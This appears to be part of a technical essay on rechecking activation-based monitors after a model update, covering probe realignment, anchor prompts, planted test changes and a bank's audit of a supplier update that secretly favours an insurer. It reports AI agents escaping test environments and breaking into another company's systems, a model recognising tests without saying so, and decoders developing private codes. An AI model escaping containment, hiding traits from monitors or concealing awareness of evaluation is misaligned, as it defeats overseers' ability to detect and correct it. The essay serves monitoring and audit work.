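Training a fresh probe may require few labelled examples. Alpman and Altun transferred probes between models and calculated how many labelled examples a fresh probe would need to match them. The number was at most 4 for XSTest, 19 and 21 for two other tasks, and 57 for predicting the difficulty of mathematics problems. They conclude that retraining takes few resources and is usually preferable when the original training texts are still available.

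Refitting is especially important if the developer used the old probe during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* warns that the old probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### What realignment repairs

If the labelled texts are no longer available, an auditor can try to reuse the old probe by fitting a map between the two models' activations. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to Ah′, where h′ is the new model's activation. The same map can be used for every probe that reads that layer.

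Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The repaired cases included 51 of the 54 for the personal-information probe, whose AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each new activation with the right old one.

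A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would pass by recovering to only 0.85. The personal-information and harmfulness probes far exceeded this standard, recovering nearly all of their lost AUC or more.

Realignment has been less reliable in other settings. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realigned probes sometimes did worse than fresh probes, or even than the frozen ones. In their own tests, realignment preserved AUC but often left the threshold wrong. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge-regression map, and in 13 with Procrustes.

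Shrinkage is one possible reason. Suppose a map reduces the spread of the harmless scores by 10% and leaves their average unchanged. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the average is now 2.59 above it, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The auditor should recheck the threshold after realigning.

### Why realignment can hide new content

If a map from the new model's activations to the old model's were perfect, applying the old probe to the mapped activations would give the same result as running the old model on the same text. That is acceptable for judging whether a prompt is harmful, but not for predicting the new model's behaviour. If an update made the model comply with requests that it used to refuse, a refusal probe applied this way would still predict refusals.

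Realignment can also hide what fine-tuning added from tools that might otherwise reveal it. If an NLA received perfectly realigned activations from the "moon" model, it would describe the base model's activations and miss the secret word. Real maps are imperfect, so some new content may get through, but the fitting procedure favors maps that remove it or turn it into old content. Dingeto points out that realignment corrects only how a probe reads the activations and does not ensure that the model stores the right information. An auditor can use realigned activations to keep an old monitor working, but should search for changes in the new model's unmodified activations.

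The part that realignment discards may be the most useful part to examine. To isolate it, an auditor could fit a map in the opposite direction, from old activations to new ones, and calculate

r = h′ − (Bh + c)

where B is a matrix and c a constant vector. The remainder r contains whatever a linear map can't predict from the old activation. A change that is the same on every prompt ends up in c, so the auditor should also examine the average activation difference.

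### Repairing probes with anchor prompts

Anchor prompts let an auditor reuse a probe without fitting a map. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos run a fixed set of these prompts through the original model and describe every other activation by its angle to each anchor's activation. The probe takes this list of angles as input. In their tests of model updates, they join the activations from six layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

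These probes degraded less than ordinary ones after refusal fine-tuning. Their average AUC fell by 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter one. The ordinary probes lost up to 0.098 on the smaller model and 0.081 on the larger. Anchors at a single layer were less reliable and did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model.

After an update, an auditor could run the anchor prompts through the new model and replace the old anchor activations. If the update moves prompts and anchors in the same way, the angles between them should change less. Bakker and Louizos found that this usually made little difference to the six-layer probes and sometimes made them worse. On the smaller model, after fine-tuning on 512 examples, replacing the activations increased the drop in AUC from 0.033 to 0.058 with QLoRA and from 0.036 to 0.065 with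 LoRA. They conclude that new anchor activations are not a reliable replacement for the old ones.

Anchors can also hide new content, such as a direction that fine-tuning adds perpendicular to every anchor. If the original activation has length 100 and the addition has length 10, every cosine is multiplied by 0.995, whatever the new direction represents, so the probe could barely detect the addition and could not identify it. Updating the anchors could also cancel part of a change that is the same on every prompt, even though subtracting the old activations from the new ones would make that change easy to find.

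### Measuring what the old tool leaves out

For a dictionary or an NLA, the auditor can run the fairer test from the section on dictionaries, including its control with random vectors. If the tool does barely better than the control, the auditor can apply the logit lens to the part of the change that the tool misses, or train a small dictionary on that part.

The result depends on the prompts. Neutral text works for finding a constant change, but the reused dictionary missed the submarine quirk on general prompts and detected it on military ones. An auditor can choose prompt domains based on the stated purpose of the update, the supplier's commercial interests and the ways people use the model.

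The length of test inputs matters as well as their subject. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing types of probe had difficulty generalizing from short inputs to long ones. A test made up of single questions could therefore overestimate how well a monitor works on long conversations.

### Planting known changes

An auditor can estimate how often a tool misses changes by making some deliberately. The auditor fine-tunes several copies of the old model to have known traits, fine-tunes others without planting a trait, and asks a colleague who doesn't know which is which to interpret the tool's output. The auditor then calculates the detection rate from the first group and the false alarm rate from the second.

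A perfect score on a small test set still leaves considerable uncertainty about a tool's miss rate. A tool with a 14% chance of missing each change will still find all 20 planted changes about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty successes therefore can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The planted models also have to be realistic, because the training method strongly affects how easily tools can detect a trait. Besides matching how often each trait appeared, Szablewski and colleagues took two precautions an auditor could copy. They checked that the trait rarely appeared in unrelated contexts (0.14% of answers on average), and they asked a language model to guess the trait from ordinary answers. The language model had some success with one group of submarine models, so they left that group out of their main results. An auditor could find the trait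 in models like these without any internal tool.

If the supplier used preference tuning on varied data, the auditor should plant changes in the same way. Planting them by training only on a narrow set of conversations could make the tool look better than it is.

### Running two decoders side by side

A new activation decoder can fail to report what fine-tuning added, as the oracles trained on Taboo models did. An auditor with enough compute should therefore run both the old and the new decoder on activations from both models. Suppose they mention "moon" in the following shares of their descriptions:

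| Decoder | Old model's activations | New model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old model | 1% | 20% |
| Trained on the new model | 1% | 2% |

The top row suggests that fine-tuning added something connected with the moon. The low rate at the bottom right suggests that the new decoder has learned to treat it as background, so an auditor who used only that decoder would probably miss it.

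A word that appears in the descriptions is still only a lead to investigate. Dingeto took descriptions from the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims, which Dingeto considers a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A description can therefore contain a false claim without worsening the reconstruction score.

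In artificial experiments, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed private codes, in which false wording helped to rebuild the activation. Dingeto detected the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. An auditor who can't train a second reconstructor can train a probe for the suspicious word or design prompts that test it directly.

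### Controls and black-box comparisons

To rule out false leads, an auditor can run the tool on two controls: the base model's activations with random vectors added, and a fine-tune on harmless text that moves the activations by a similar amount. Adding random vectors takes little compute, but a real change can fairly easily produce a stronger signal than they do, because the model hardly uses most random directions. The harmless fine-tune is a better control but takes more compute.

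The auditor should also compare the models' answers, ideally before using the internal tools. Kempf and colleagues did this for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without access to their weights. They found, for example, that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% in the newer version. Such a comparison can suggest subjects to investigate, but Kempf and colleagues warn that researchers have not yet tested these methods enough to use them alone for rigorous safety audits.

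### A supplier's LoRA update

Suppose a bank runs an assistant on an open-weight model that a supplier maintains. The bank uses a probe at layer 20 to monitor for requests for help with fraud, and has a dictionary and an NLA for the same layer. The supplier sends a LoRA update to make the assistant friendlier. Without telling the bank, the supplier has also trained the assistant to favour one insurance company.

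The correction comes as a separate file, so the bank can switch it off to recover the old model. Because it affects layers 8 to 31, the tools at layer 20 could detect a change. The results below are invented.

| Step | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | False alarms rise from 10 to 34 per 1,000 harmless prompts, while AUC falls only from 0.970 to 0.968. After a reset, the probe catches 138 of 200 fraudulent requests, down from 150. | Keep the new threshold for now and train a fresh probe. |
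| 2. Fresh probe | It catches 152 of the 200 at the same false-positive rate. | Replace the old probe. |
| 3. Activation difference | On neutral prompts, the dictionary captures 12% of the change and 10% of random vectors. The logit lens links the missing part to greetings. | Don't rely on the old labels. Check whether anything besides tone has changed. |
| 4. Domain prompts | The activation shift is 0.1 for most banking questions and 0.4 for questions about insurance. | Concentrate on insurance. |
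| 5. Planted changes | The NLA names the favoured product in 13 of 20 fine-tunes that the bank trained itself. | Treat a clean result as weak evidence. |
| 6. Decoders | On insurance prompts, the old NLA names one insurer in 18% of descriptions of the new model and none of the old. The bank can't afford to train a new NLA. | Test that insurer's name directly. |
| 7. Controls and answers | A harmless fine-tune of similar size produces no mentions. The new model recommends the insurer first in 122 of 200 answers, compared with 41 for the old model. | Reject the update and ask the supplier to explain. |

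A bank that cared only about its fraud monitor could have stopped after the second step and approved the update. The bank would have had a better probe but would not have known that the assistant now favoured an insurer.

The internal tools drew the bank's attention to insurance, but the bank could have found the same preference at the start by comparing answers to insurance questions. If the preference had appeared only for customers from one town, the bank would probably have missed it with either approach, unless its prompts happened to mention that town.

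### Who can run the checks

A developer can run the whole sequence if it has kept its earlier checkpoints and the tools' training data. So can a company that uses an open-weight model and keeps the old weights. A customer with only online access to a closed model can compare answers, but only if the developer still offers the old version or the customer has saved that version's answers.

An auditor who expects to lose access to the old model can save its activations on a fixed set of prompts. Saving the activation at one token in each of 1,000 prompts takes about 8 megabytes per layer, assuming 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. The auditor can then calculate activation differences after the old model is gone, but only on those prompts. If the results suggest a change related to insurance, for example, the auditor can't collect the old model's activations on more insurance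 questions.

Outside investigators sometimes lack the model access needed to run the activation tests described here. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR reported that it couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told it the company's own researchers couldn't either.

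Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. These evaluators would need earlier checkpoints as well as the current model to test a reused tool properly.

Developers already use these tools in important settings. Google DeepMind's research on probes informed the misuse monitors in Gemini, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The NLAs' descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

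Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, but the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

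Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly laboratories recheck their monitors when a model changes. Shire and Kim state that their study assumes a model is replaced while the probe and threshold stay the same. Their results show what would happen to such a monitor, but not whether any laboratory uses one this way. Developers could make their rechecking easier to judge by publishing, for each new model, which checkpoint they used to build each monitor, when they last tested its threshold and how many planted changes their tools found.
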